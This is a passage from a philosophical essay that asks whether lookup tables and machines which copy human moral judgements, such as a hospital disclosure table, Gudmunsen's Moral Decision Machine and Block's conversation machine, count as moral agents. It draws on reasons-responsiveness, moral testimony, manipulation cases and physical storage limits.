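According to another proposal, reasons affected the verdict on the marathon runner when the ethicist filled in row 6, long before the nurse made her query.

Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, distinguishes original decisions from derivative ones in a way that fits this proposal. A sport's governing body makes an original decision when it writes a rule, and a referee makes a derivative one when he applies it. Alrawashdeh also describes a nurse in an emergency department who sorts patients using the hospital's guidelines. A woman in her early twenties arrives with chest pain, and since young women rarely have heart problems, the guidelines put her near the back of the queue. She has a heart attack while she waits. If the guidelines were flawed, Alrawashdeh thinks whoever wrote them is responsible, because the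 nurse did his job correctly.

The device's decisions are even more derivative than the triage nurse's, since it doesn't have to interpret anything. But the fact that the reasons were weighed earlier can't be enough to rule out moral agency, because that is also true of the nurse, and he is still a moral agent. He could have noticed that the woman was grey and sweating, and disobeyed the guidelines. He needed only to be able to reconsider them that evening, whether or not he did.

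Habit causes a similar problem. Suppose a nurse decided in her first year never to talk about patients at home, and thirty years later it doesn't cross her mind to do so. She considered the reasons decades ago, but she still deserves credit for her silence. Fischer and Ravizza themselves let responsibility depend on the past. Someone who drinks until he loses control may respond to reasons no better than someone who lost control through no fault of his own, but he can be responsible for what he then does because he chose to drink. A delay between reasoning and acting therefore can't disqualify the table. It matters much more that the nurse did her own thinking, while the table's entries came from another person.

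Reasons also had some effect on what happened that evening. The ethicist's reasoning explains why row 6 contains "tell", and the brother's race explains why the device printed row 6 and not row 5.

Engineers who want to keep people in charge of automated systems sometimes deliberately separate responsiveness to reasons from responsible agency. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes a framework that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven built on Fischer and Ravizza's theory. In this framework, a "system" includes a machine and the people and institutions around it. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person who understands what the system can do and appreciates their own responsibility for it. A hospital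 with an exhaustive lookup table and a well-trained ethicist might satisfy both conditions, because the table would help the hospital track reasons and the ethicist would answer for the results. On this view, sensitivity to moral reasons is part of what makes a machine a good tool, and the responsible agent is to be found among the people.

### Entries that don't depend on one another

A third way to exclude the table is to look at what happens when somebody corrects it. Suppose the ethicist returns from retirement and says she used to give patients' refusals too much weight. She now thinks the answer for situation 5, where the relative is at risk but the disclosure can wait, should be "tell". The technician changes row 5, and the other seven rows stay the same.

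On the scoresheet, he could make the same correction by letting a refusal cost 1 point instead of 3.

| Situation | Total when a refusal costs 3 | Verdict | Total when a refusal costs 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | tell | 3 | tell |
| 2 | 5 | tell | 5 | tell |
| 3 | 1 | tell | 1 | tell |
| 4 | 3 | tell | 3 | tell |
| 5 | −1 | do not tell | 1 | tell |
| 6 | 1 | tell | 3 | tell |
| 7 | −3 | do not tell | −1 | do not tell |
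| 8 | −1 | do not tell | 1 | tell |

The decision in situation 5 changes as she wanted, but so does the decision in situation 8, which involves the cousin who is leaving the country tonight and whose own health isn't at risk. The ethicist may not like this, and might decide that the technician should have raised the points for risk instead, which would have changed the decision in situation 5 but not in situation 8. Either way, she would be arguing about how much a consideration matters, and her answer would affect cases she hadn't mentioned. In the table, each entry is right or wrong by itself, so correcting one doesn't affect the others.

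The independence of the entries also undermines Fischer and Ravizza's reason for accepting weak reactivity. They treat one reaction as a sign of a general capacity because they think a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. This is plausible for Fred, who would use the same legs and much the same will to escape a fire as to attend a wedding. But a table could list "go out" for the fire and "stay in" for the wedding, and the entry for the fire would not show whether the device could react to the wedding. The disclosure table passed the weak reactivity test above only because the test assumes that one reaction is evidence of a general capacity, which is not true of tables.

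The exhaustive table contains every reaction, so no one has to infer a general capacity from just one. But each reaction is there because the ethicist thought of it, and no capacity in the table accounts for them all.

People, like tables, sometimes fail to extend a correction to similar cases. A nurse whose manager tells her off for discussing patients in the lift may carry on doing it in the canteen. A child who has been corrected on seven times eight may still get six times nine wrong. If responding to reasons required every correction to spread to every similar case, nobody would do it. A reasonable requirement is that some corrections spread because the agent sees what the cases have in common. Ordinary people meet this requirement easily. People who follow rules also meet it, because they often ask whether a change to one rule affects another.

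A defender of the exhaustive table can point out that its corrections seem to spread too. If a nurse argued with it about situation 5 and won, its later verdict on the cousin would also change, provided the ethicist would have changed hers, because the table contains an entry for "situation 8, after losing an argument about situation 5". Only the technician's corrections fail to spread, and he makes them by altering the machine's insides, whereas we don't usually test whether a person responds to reasons by altering her brain.

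That is true, but the technician's correction shows which parts of the device depend on which others, and conversation can't show that. The ethicist wrote the entries for life both before and after the argument, and the later entries don't depend on the earlier ones. Of the three proposals, this one best excludes the table without also excluding habit and rule-following, because it identifies exactly what people have and the table lacks. It also implies that the right counterfactuals aren't enough, so a behaviourist on the stronger reading will reject it.

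### The entries that nobody reads

Unused rows are a problem for anyone who relies on a purely counterfactual test, as they were for behaviourists. Suppose the nurse's three answers set three switches, which send a current to one of eight memory cells, and the printer prints the word in that cell. When the nurse asks about the marathon runner on the evening before the race, the current goes to cell 6 and the printer prints "tell". Now suppose that the technician had written "tell" over cells 5, 7 and 8 that afternoon, so that all eight cells contained the same word. The device would then be no better than a tape with only "tell" on it. Yet when the nurse asked about the runner, the same switches would close, the current would still go to cell 6 and the printer would still print "tell".

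If the original table responded to the brother's danger and the altered one didn't, that difference was due entirely to three cells that did nothing that evening.

In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), Tim Maudlin raises a similar problem to argue against the theory that a system is conscious because it runs the right program. He starts from the plausible claim that what someone experiences at a given time depends only on what is physically happening in her at that time. Nobody could give her a toothache, or cure one, by putting an inert object in the room that had no effect on her. But a machine runs a program only if it goes through the right series of steps and would have taken other steps if the input had been different.

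*Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* describes the two machines in Maudlin's argument. Klara can run the program on any input. Olympia goes through the same series of states as Klara does for one particular input but can't handle any other, so its activity looks too trivial to count as running the program. Maudlin then places a spare Klara next to each of Olympia's states, ready to take over if the input is different. The whole arrangement would now respond correctly to any input, but on the original input the spare Klaras do nothing. If their presence makes the arrangement conscious, idle machinery can create an experience. If it doesn't, a system can run the right program without being conscious. Maudlin concludes that no acceptable computational theory of consciousness is possible.

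In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle discusses a version of Maudlin's machine with extra tanks, floats and chains. These would make the machine behave differently if it started from a different point, though it never does. Hardcastle replies that Maudlin has confused an algorithm, the general procedure for computing something, with the actual computations, and that a computational theory of consciousness is still possible.

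Maudlin's argument doesn't apply to the hospital case without changes. He can say that idle parts are irrelevant to a pain because a pain exists entirely while someone feels it. But being a moral agent means having certain capacities, and idle parts are often relevant to a capacity. A fire extinguisher that hangs on the wall all year makes the ward safer even if nothing ever burns. Cells 5, 7 and 8 are likewise relevant to whether the table *can* respond to reasons.

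The difficulty returns when we ask whether the device responded to a reason on that evening, and so whether it could be responsible for that verdict. Frankfurt thought Black had no bearing on Jones's responsibility because a fact is relevant to someone's responsibility only if it helps to explain what he did. The unread cells don't seem to explain why the device printed "tell", just as the unused chip doesn't explain Jones's vote. This principle led Fischer and Ravizza to look only at the actual mechanism. Here it seems to leave them with a single cell containing the word "tell", which doesn't respond to anything.

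The same problem arises for people, as Carolina Sartorio has pointed out. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* retells her example of Frank, who shoots his enemy out of revenge but would have held back if he had learned that the man had five children to support. Insensitive Frank shoots his own enemy for a similar reason, but would have done so even if he had learned this. Fischer and Ravizza want to say that only Frank is responsible, but neither man has learned about any children, and the two shootings seem to have come about in the same way. Sartorio responds by counting absences as causes, so that the absence of five hungry children is among the causes of what Frank did. This doesn't help with the table, because whether an absence made a difference to the printed word depends on what the unread cells contain.

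*Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* offers a different solution. Frank and Insensitive Frank acted on similar beliefs that their enemy should die, but Frank's belief was open to revision, while no evidence could change Insensitive Frank's. The shootings were therefore produced by different mental states, even though nothing tested the difference that day. The article compares Insensitive Frank's belief to a delusion, such as a patient's conviction that an impostor has replaced his friend, which is abnormal even when nobody is arguing with him.

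Cell 6 has no such property. It contains the same word in the original table and the altered one, and nothing about that word makes it more open to revision in one than in the other. Defenders of the table would have to say that the mechanism is the whole table, not the cell, and they have a fair argument for this. When we ask what would have happened in situation 5, we imagine the device still finding a row and printing it, whereas Black's chip would have replaced Jones's deliberation with something else. If finding a row and printing it is the mechanism, all the rows belong to it, and the original table responds to reasons in a way that the altered one doesn't.

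This makes the result depend on how broadly we describe the mechanism, but we can compare devices without settling that. Frankfurt asked what we could take away without changing what happened or why. Suppose we remove everything a device wasn't using when the nurse asked about the marathon runner, and then count the situations in which it can still give the ethicist's verdict. The table keeps only row 6, so it can deal with one situation in eight. An exhaustive table would keep one entry out of more than anyone could count. The two-sentence rulebook keeps its second sentence, about patients who refuse, and can still deal with four situations. The scoresheet keeps the 3 points it takes away for a refusal and the 2 points each for risk and urgency, and loses only the point for consent. It still gives the right verdict in seven situations, failing only in situation 3, where the total falls to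 zero and the verdict is wrongly "do not tell".

Doing well in this comparison isn't enough to make the scoresheet a moral agent, since a bathroom scale would do well in a similar one. But the comparison helps show what it means for the mechanism behind an action to respond to reasons, and people seem to have mechanisms of this kind. When a good nurse overrides the patient's refusal, she does so reluctantly, and the same respect for his wishes that makes her reluctant would have kept her quiet if there had been no race. A nurse who had memorized the eight rows would also have been paying attention to the patient, and that attention would have made her stop and think if he had said that he was afraid of his brother. If we considered only the row she remembered, we would miss this, and she might look as limited as the table.

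## Whether judgement taken from someone else can be one's own

A nurse who relies on an ethicist's verdicts can still notice something about the patient that the ethicist never considered, but a machine built entirely from other people's decisions has no judgement besides theirs. One example is Gudmunsen's Moral Decision Machine, which copies what people did in matching situations in the past. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, he argues that the machine would respond to moral reasons about as well as people do, but wouldn't be a moral agent because it takes all its moral judgement from others.

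### The Moral Decision Machine

Each entry in the machine's database is a "snapshot" of one past decision. The machine uses sensors, internet searches and its memory to gather the facts it needs to find a match. In Gudmunsen's main example, it negotiates with a hostage-taker at two in the morning. There is one hostage, the building has three entrances and the media are interested. The machine finds a similar past siege and does what the negotiator did there, which includes explaining its actions and giving instructions. It searches again when the situation changes significantly.

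Gudmunsen uses the example against philosophers who think no machine could respond adequately to moral reasons. The machine contains no moral rules, so it is unaffected when some of them object that morality cannot be reduced to rules for a machine to apply. It also acts as people do without having emotions or an evolutionary history, which others say a machine would need.

Gudmunsen considers eight objections. Three concern whether anybody could build the database, and he mainly answers that two situations need to match only in the facts that matter morally. The rest concern whether the machine really responds to moral reasons. One is that it would copy people's mistakes, but he points out that people who make occasional mistakes still respond adequately to moral reasons.

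The machine might also be erratic. If a cautious negotiator's tactics fail, the next matching snapshot might come from somebody who immediately plans to storm the building. Gudmunsen replies that most negotiators would respond to much the same reasons, so the machine might seem odd without being incompetent. But this reply overlooks earlier commitments. Suppose the cautious negotiator had promised that nobody would come in. If the machine ignores earlier promises when it looks for a match, it may break this one without registering it. If it takes them into account, the database needs separate entries for different histories and starts to look like an exhaustive table.

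The most important objection here is that the machine doesn't use its own moral judgement. Gudmunsen answers that someone who uses a calculator to respond to a reason is still acting for herself. He adds that the database is inside the machine and central to how it works, so it is as much the machine's own as a brain is a person's. But "own" has two meanings here. If a nurse remembers word for word what her grandmother said about gossip, the memory is her own because it is in her head, but the opinion may still be only her grandmother's. The database belongs to the machine in the way the memory belongs to the nurse, which doesn't make the judgements in it the machine's own. Gudmunsen himself later argues that the machine lacks values of its own.

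### Doing right because someone says so

Suppose a new nurse called Nora rings the ethicist about the marathon runner. The ethicist tells her to phone the brother, and Nora does it without asking why or thinking about it herself. She trusts the ethicist, who is nearly always right. If the ethicist is right again, Nora has done the right thing, but many people would feel she should have done more than follow instructions.

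*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* cites Guy Fletcher's observation that pure moral deference seems problematic in a way that other forms of deference don't. Nobody would mind, for example, if Nora took the ethicist's word for when the pharmacy closes. The philosopher Alison Hills (2009) gives the example of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat and has recently realised that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills calls someone a "pessimist" about moral testimony if they think there are strong reasons not to form moral beliefs this way. Pessimists object to deference, which for Hills means believing something because somebody has said it, whatever other evidence one has. They don't usually object to children learning right from wrong from adults, or to adults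 taking advice and thinking it over.

Pessimists disagree about what is wrong with deferring. Hills (2013) discusses several possibilities in *Moral Testimony*, including that there is no moral knowledge to pass on, that testimony can't pass it on, and that trusting such testimony damages one's character. Her own explanation is that people who defer lack moral understanding. Eleanor, for example, might believe that eating meat is wrong but fail to see that this includes chicken. Sarah McGrath and Paulina Sliwa think the problem is practical, because it is very hard to tell who has better moral judgement than oneself. Andreas Mogensen thinks people who defer are inauthentic, because the beliefs that guide them don't express who they are.

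A thought experiment in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (Gogoshin, 2023) fits Mogensen's explanation well. Adam has to make an end-of-life decision for his father and can't bring himself to do it. He asks for advice from Hal, an AI system that has observed him long enough to predict most of his choices. Gogoshin thinks we wouldn't criticise Adam for this and that he remains responsible for the decision. Hal's advice comes from outside Adam but expresses Adam's values and his father's, whereas the ethicist's instruction to Nora expresses the ethicist's values.

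Some philosophers are much less worried about relying on moral testimony. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony gives people knowledge at best, not understanding, but argues that relying on it is therefore less than ideal rather than bad. If Nora had ignored the ethicist, she wouldn't have understood the case any better, and with the race due to start in the morning, the brother might have died.

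Gudmunsen asks which of these worries apply to the Moral Decision Machine. He says it defers, because it treats what the person in the snapshot did as settling what to do, even though that person never meant to advise anyone. He doesn't think it matters that moral authorities are hard to identify, because the machine is "morally blind" and it is as reasonable for it to rely on people as for a blind person to rely on directions. He also doesn't think it lacks understanding, since it responds adequately to moral reasons. But its actions don't come from its own capacities or values. If deference undermines autonomy, and responsibility requires autonomy, the machine can't be responsible for what it does and so isn't a moral agent.

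He applies the same reasoning to many other artificial systems, because they can respond to moral reasons only by taking their moral judgements from people and so are not autonomous. These include systems that learn from human supervisors' feedback. He treats systems that work from large databases of human text, such as language models, as a possible borderline case.

Gudmunsen's claim about autonomy needs a closer look, but he also dismisses the other two worries too easily. A blind person who walks into a wall can stop trusting whoever gave the directions, but the machine can't discover that one of its negotiators was reckless, so it can't become more careful about whom it copies. Gudmunsen also says earlier in the same chapter that the machine might be unable to express, identify or understand the reasons it acts for. He can then infer understanding from responsiveness only if understanding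 a reason requires only responding to it.

### Six abilities

Hills thinks it takes much more. The ethicist could have told Nora that she should phone because the brother is in danger and there is no time to go back to the patient. Nora would then know why she should phone, but might still be unable to use this explanation in any other case. Hills thinks she would need six abilities to understand why. The table below applies them to the marathon runner and shows whether the disclosure table has them.

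| Ability | In the marathon case | Does the disclosure table have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Follow the ethicist when she explains why Nora should phone | No, it accepts only three yes/no answers |
| Explain the matter in one's own words | Tell a colleague why | No, it prints only verdicts |
| Draw the conclusion from the reasons | Conclude from the danger and the lack of time that she should phone | It prints the right verdict |
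| Draw a similar conclusion from similar reasons | Decide about a sister who is going diving tomorrow, or a flatmate at risk of infection | It prints the right verdict for the sister but has no rows for flatmates |
| Given the conclusion, identify the reasons | Say what makes it right to phone | No |
| Given a similar conclusion, identify the similar reasons | Say what makes it right to warn the flatmate | No |

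The table gives the right answer about the sister because the nurse does most of the judging. She sees that diving with a weak heart is like running with one, so she enters the same three answers, and the device looks up row 6 again.

Searching the table backwards, from verdicts to facts, doesn't provide the fifth ability. Five rows contain "tell", so the verdict alone doesn't identify a single row. Even if the technician points to row 6, the row doesn't show which of its three facts count in favour of telling the brother.

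The exhaustive table would seem to have all six abilities. It could respond to the ethicist's explanation with an intelligent question, and identify the reasons for any verdict within its limit. But its explanations would be in the ethicist's words, and Hills requires people to use their own. This requirement matters because a nurse who can only recite an explanation may not know which parts of it she could leave out. The table could print a shorter version for a nurse in a hurry, but the ethicist would have chosen what to cut. Hills describes understanding as a grasp of how moral reasons connect with moral conclusions. Anyone who thinks this grasp is more than a capacity to produce the right outputs will deny that the table has it, while a behaviourist will say that grasping a reason consists only in having the six abilities.

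In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills defines it too narrowly, as the abilities to give and follow explanations. A shy nurse may see at once that a patient doesn't want his mother in the room, and always be right about such things, yet be unable to tell a student how she knew. It would be strange to credit a student who explains things fluently with more moral understanding than this nurse.

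Sliwa's objection defends inarticulate people, but it doesn't help the disclosure table. If explanations don't matter, the table's eight correct verdicts might seem to be enough, even though it does worst at explaining. But Sliwa's ability is an ability to *know*, and the nurse has it because she can tell what is happening to the patient in front of her. The table depends on someone else to notice the facts and describe them. Sliwa also complains that Hills can't account for the importance of first-personal experience, such as that of a nurse who once heard colleagues discuss her own illness in a corridor. The table has no experience to learn from.

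### Acting for the right reason

Kant described a shopkeeper who gives customers the correct change only because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He does the right thing, but his action has no moral worth, meaning that he deserves no moral credit for it. As Semler explains, the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's theory of moral worth is about why the same action can earn different people different degrees of praise or blame. She argues that people deserve praise for doing the right thing if they do it for the reasons that make it right. Julia Markovits (2010) defends a similar view, that an action has moral worth when the agent's reasons for doing it coincide with the reasons that justify it.

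Neither view requires people to know that they are acting well. Arpaly gives the example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing this is wrong. On her reading, Huck deserves credit because he has come to see Jim as a person and acts on this, although he couldn't explain it.

Nora phones because the ethicist told her to. The call is right because the brother is in danger and there is little time, and it would have been right even if the ethicist had said nothing. On Arpaly's and Markovits's views, then, Nora deserves little credit for the call itself. She may deserve some for wanting to do right by the patient and his brother, and for asking someone wise.

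The moral version of Block's argument needs the premise that a moral agent must be capable of moral judgement of its own. A critic might object that someone who could only defer to a wise authority would still be acting morally. That seems right if she looked for a wise authority and would stop listening to a cruel one, but doing either takes moral judgement. If she can do neither, it is hard to see what she deserves credit for. The hospital device didn't choose the ethicist, and it would print a cruel person's verdicts in the same way.

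It is also doubtful that the disclosure table acts for any reason. The brother's danger helps explain why the device prints "tell", because it is one of the three facts that select row 6. Gudmunsen thinks this kind of connection is enough for the Moral Decision Machine to act for reasons. He argues that moral reasons depend on ordinary facts, and that the machine responds to the same facts as the person in the snapshot, so it acts for the same reasons. But a smoke alarm also responds to a fact that gives people a reason to leave the building, and saving them isn't the alarm's reason for sounding.

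Gudmunsen's argument has a further difficulty. Suppose the cautious negotiator was cautious only because a failed raid would have cost him his promotion. His snapshot records the facts of the siege and what he did, and it would be the same if he had been thinking only of the hostage. If the machine acts for the negotiator's reasons, it acts out of ambition whenever it copies him. If it acts for the good reasons the situation provided, it doesn't get those reasons from him, and Gudmunsen needs to explain how it gets them.

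The ethicist's table has the same problem. If she had written row 6 to please the hospital's lawyers, it would contain the same word, but she would have deserved much less credit for the decision. An exhaustive table would also contain her justifications, but someone who wanted to please the lawyers could have written good ones.

### Whether history matters

Besides responsiveness to reasons, Fischer and Ravizza require that the mechanism behind an action be the agent's own. People make it their own by taking responsibility for it, usually as they grow up. This has three parts:

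- the person sees herself as an agent whose choices affect the world;
- she accepts that other people may fairly resent, thank or blame her for what she does;
- she bases these beliefs on her evidence in an appropriate way.

A child who breaks a cup in a temper and sees how upset her father is has some evidence for the first two beliefs. The disclosure table has no beliefs about itself. An exhaustive table might print "It was my decision, and you have every right to be angry", but the ethicist wrote that sentence before anyone was angry.

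Alfred Mele's best-known case shows why philosophers add a condition of this sort. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard and loves it. Her colleague Beth has a fuller life and works less, so the dean hires scientists who secretly change Beth's values to match Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new values when she reflects on them. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth, to a significant extent, isn't. Since their minds are now alike in the relevant ways, the difference must lie in how they became that way.

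Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson disagree. Frankfurt thinks what matters is the sort of person someone is, not how she became that way. We all owe our characters to circumstances we didn't control, and he sees no paradox in a manipulator creating a morally free agent. The uncomfortable result is that Beth is fully responsible as soon as the dean's scientists finish with her.

Machines are more like Ernie, a character in another of Mele's cases, than like Beth. A being called Diana assembles a human embryo atom by atom. She knows enough about the laws of nature and the state of the universe to foresee that the embryo will become Ernie, and that thirty years later he will think carefully and then do exactly what she wanted. Fischer holds that Ernie is responsible and Beth isn't, because the scientists overrode values that Beth already had, while Ernie had none for Diana to override. On this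 view, Ernie's way of deciding is his own even though Diana planned it. If Fischer is right, being designed doesn't by itself prevent a machine from being responsible.

Gudmunsen thinks that Ernie isn't responsible either. He adapts an account by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, on which the "causal source" of an action is, roughly, the cause on which the action most reliably depends. His condition is that an agent isn't autonomous in an action if the action's causal source is something another agent did. Diana's assembly of the embryo is the source of what Ernie does, and designers are usually the source of what their machines do. Diana and the designers need not have intended the results, but they must be agents, because other causes don't seem to remove responsibility. An inattentive driver who hits a pothole is still responsible for the crash, even if the pothole is its causal source.

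This condition explains what is wrong with the hospital device, since the verdicts depend on what the ethicist decided. But Mele imagines a case in which Beth gets her new values from passing through a strange electrical field. Gudmunsen accepts that the condition doesn't count against her autonomy here, because no agent is involved. This is odd, since she had no more say in the change than when the scientists made it.

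The consequence is worse for machines. Suppose a copy of the Moral Decision Machine, with the same entries, came into existence by accident. It would act just as the original does, so by Gudmunsen's reasoning it would respond adequately to moral reasons. It would also satisfy his condition about causal sources, because no agent's action produced its entries. Unless he has another reason to exclude it, he would have to call the copy a moral agent and deny that the original is one. It seems more natural to say that neither is a moral agent.

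### Parents and teachers

A nurse may keep patients' secrets because her mother taught her never to gossip, and her mother may have learned this from a priest. If borrowed judgement disqualifies a lookup table from being a moral agent, it seems to disqualify the nurse too. Erich Matthew Jones defends the view that testimony is the only foundational source of justification for moral beliefs. If he is right, every justified moral belief the nurse has ultimately rests on what other people told her.

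Gogoshin makes the same point in reply to people who object that machines could never author their own values. Human values also come at least partly from outside. Frankfurt and Watson give the usual answer, that a person's values are their own if they endorse them on reflection. Gogoshin replies that we can still ask where those values came from and whether we can ever meaningfully claim them. The nurse approves of her mother's rule because she thinks people deserve privacy, but she learned that from somebody too.

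Gudmunsen replies that parents and teachers may cause some of what a person does, but not enough to undermine her autonomy in general. A cult might undermine it, and he thinks someone indoctrinated from birth by a cult would probably not be responsible. He also thinks that evolution protects people. Our bodies and many of our desires, such as those for sugar and salt, come from natural forces rather than anyone's plan, so another agent would have to overcome them as well as our reasoning to undermine our autonomy.

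The reply about evolution seems beside the point, because an evolved liking for salt doesn't make a nurse's views on confidentiality any more her own. The reply about parents is more plausible, but it depends on a count of actions. It would be better to know what a person with an ordinary upbringing can do, and the table can't, that makes her judgements her own.

One answer is that people can extend, revise and reject what they learned. The nurse's mother warned her about gossip over the garden fence and never mentioned phones, but the nurse sees for herself that she mustn't send a friend a photograph of a patient's chart. Later she decides that the rule has exceptions, because keeping quiet about the runner's heart could kill his brother. Her mother may also have taught her that the eldest man in a family should hear bad news before the patient does, but she stops believing this after watching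 a few patients suffer from it. In each case the nurse started with what her mother taught her and made the decision herself.

Her judgements can draw on what others taught her, as long as they depend on her own assessment of the case. Her critics can say that she rejected one lesson only by relying on others, and this is probably true. Perhaps a teacher taught her to question customs, and her sympathy for the patients came from her father. But no single teacher foresaw how the lessons would conflict on the ward or told her which should give way.

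People who never reject anything their parents taught them can still be moral agents, as long as they could reconsider if they met a good enough reason. A child raised in the cult, who learns that doubt is a sin and never meets anyone from outside, loses much of this ability, so we blame her less for what she does. Beth may be different again. Her values are hardly hers on the day after the scientists' visit, but if she lives with them for ten years, tests them against what happens to her and drops the ones that make no sense, it becomes much harder to say that they still belong to the dean.

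Altepeter reports in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* that Hills thinks a virtuous person is "her own moral compass" and doesn't merely have access to one. The hospital device gives the ward access to the ethicist's judgement. The nurse once had only her mother's judgement to rely on, and she became her own compass as she learned to correct it.

### A table that rewrites its own entries

If the ability to revise is so important, the technician might try to add it. Suppose he programs the device to reverse a row's verdict after two complaints about it. A patient in situation 6 complains when he learns that a nurse phoned his brother after he had refused consent, and then another patient in the same situation complains too. The device changes row 6 to "do not tell", so the next marathon runner gets no warning. His family might have complained if they had known about the risk, but nobody tells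 them, so the new verdict is likely to stay.

This device revises what the ethicist taught it according to how many complaints it receives, whether or not they are justified. A nurse who received the same two complaints would remember that both brothers were in danger. She might apologise to the patients and still decide that she would do the same again. The device also took its rule for rewriting rows from somebody else, and it cannot revise that rule. The exhaustive table contains entries for changes of mind, but the ethicist made those revisions too.

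A more ambitious technician could add a program that examines each complaint, works out which consideration it concerns, and then checks every other row where that consideration matters. The program would have to represent privacy, danger and urgency separately from the verdicts, as the scoresheet does, and be able to change how much each counts. The device would no longer be a lookup table, since it would do more than find rows. The rows would be its memory, and the program might be a moral agent. It could be one even though the ethicist supplied its first eight verdicts, just as the nurse can be one despite having learned from the mother's lessons. But the program would have to be able to tell when a patient's complaint was justified, and sometimes to conclude that the ethicist had been wrong.

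## Whether moral decisions can all be listed in advance

The exhaustive table has raised difficulties for almost every view so far, but no such table exists. One reason to doubt that one ever could is that the list would be too long to write or store. Another is that morality might not be something that can be listed, even with unlimited storage.

### How long the list would be

With twenty yes/no features, the disclosure table would have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries and still describe a patient and a family only crudely. The number of entries grows much faster if a decision may depend on earlier cases, because each of the roughly one million possible first cases can be followed by any of the same number of second cases.

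| Successive decisions | Features in each | Possible histories | Time to decide them all, at one per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2³ = 8 | 8 seconds |
| 1 | 20 | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 | 12 days |
| 2 | 20 | 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² | 35,000 years |
| 10 | 20 | 2²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 5 × 10⁵² years |

A table for ten decisions also needs entries for the first nine, but these add only about one part in a million to the total. Some of the histories could never happen, such as those in which a patient is unconscious and arguing with the nurse at the same time. But even if only one in a billion were possible, about 1.6 × 10⁵¹ would remain.

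Block makes a similar estimate for his conversation machine. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might take a hundred turns of one sentence each, so there would be (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe.

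### Block's replies

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. Whether that is enough depends on the kind of claim he is attacking. Defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly makes a claim about a concept, and an imaginary counterexample can refute such a claim. For example, an imaginary widow of twenty-five would refute a definition of a widow as an old woman in black. An imaginary machine could likewise refute a behaviourist's claim that being a moral agent just is having the capacity to decide well.

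A behaviourist could treat the definition as more like a law of psychology, which a physically impossible machine might not threaten. Block replies that nobody has given any reason to think psychologists would find such a law useful. He adds that the obstacles to building the machine, such as limits on how densely one can store information and how fast signals travel, belong to physics. In a world with different physics, the machine might exist alongside people with exactly our psychology.

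He also thinks the machine may be more feasible than it seems. If matter were infinitely divisible, the machine's tapes could fit inside a human head. He imagines electron-sized creatures making the recordings.

Block also suggests more practical ways to save space. The judge could keep to Basic English, which has 850 words. The machine could also search a tree instead of a list of strings. If the judge types fifty of the hundred sentences and the tree holds one reply to each, there are (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ complete conversations instead of 10¹⁵⁰⁰, which is far fewer but still far too many to store. People also misread questions, get bored and complain about how long the test is taking. A machine that only had to converse as well as most people might manage with relatively few trees and some tricks like those in Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program. Block admits that such tricks only postpone the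 combinatorial explosion. Tricks such as changing the subject would also be less useful in a hospital, where a nurse who asks about the marathon runner needs an answer.

A critic might object that any such table stops at some limit, while a person can always take one more question. Block points out that people have limits too, because they die, and few could get through a ninety-year test. The critic can reply that people would go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never got tired. But this requires distinguishing the mechanism that understands language from memory, motivation and the rest, and Block thinks a behaviourist isn't entitled to those distinctions.

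The size of the table also motivates Dennett's proposal that an intelligent system must reply sensibly without an exponential search. Block argues that this proposal faces a dilemma. If it means that the system must avoid exponential growth altogether, humans might fail the requirement, because our thinking may itself involve exponential growth and succeed only because our problems are short enough. If it means that the system must delay that growth long enough to get the job done, a cleverly compressed version of Block's own machine might meet the requirement. This second objection depends on whether any such machine could delay the growth for long enough.

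### How much would fit in the universe

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that a memorising machine is conceivable, and that passing the Turing test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that very weak assumptions about physics are enough to rule the machine out in practice.

He begins with the smallest region that could store a bit, which is about 10⁻³⁵ metres across according to quantum theory. If bits filled the universe at that density, there would be about 10¹⁸⁴ of them, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. A table with a separate entry for every message of *n* bits needs 2ⁿ entries, so the universe could not hold a table for messages longer than about 670 bits. Written English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the limit is about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a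 minute to say. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would rise only to about 800 words, or less than five minutes of speech.

A judge can't try every possible conversation, so Shieber also needs a way to infer a general capacity from a sample. He compares the problem to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red region. If three-quarters of a large number of darts land on red, red very probably covers at least half of the board. Similarly, suppose a judge picks *k* conversations at random and a machine handles at least three-quarters of them sensibly. If the machine could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance of its doing this well would be less than e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand. A machine that passes can therefore almost certainly handle at least half of all possible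 conversations, and no machine has room to store that many replies separately.

Shieber also answers Block's point about infinitely divisible matter. According to work in quantum gravity, the information in a region is limited by its surface area, whatever the matter inside is made of. This reduces the universe's capacity to roughly 10¹²⁰ bits. Block can still argue that the machine is logically possible, but he seems to have been wrong that nothing in physics rules it out.

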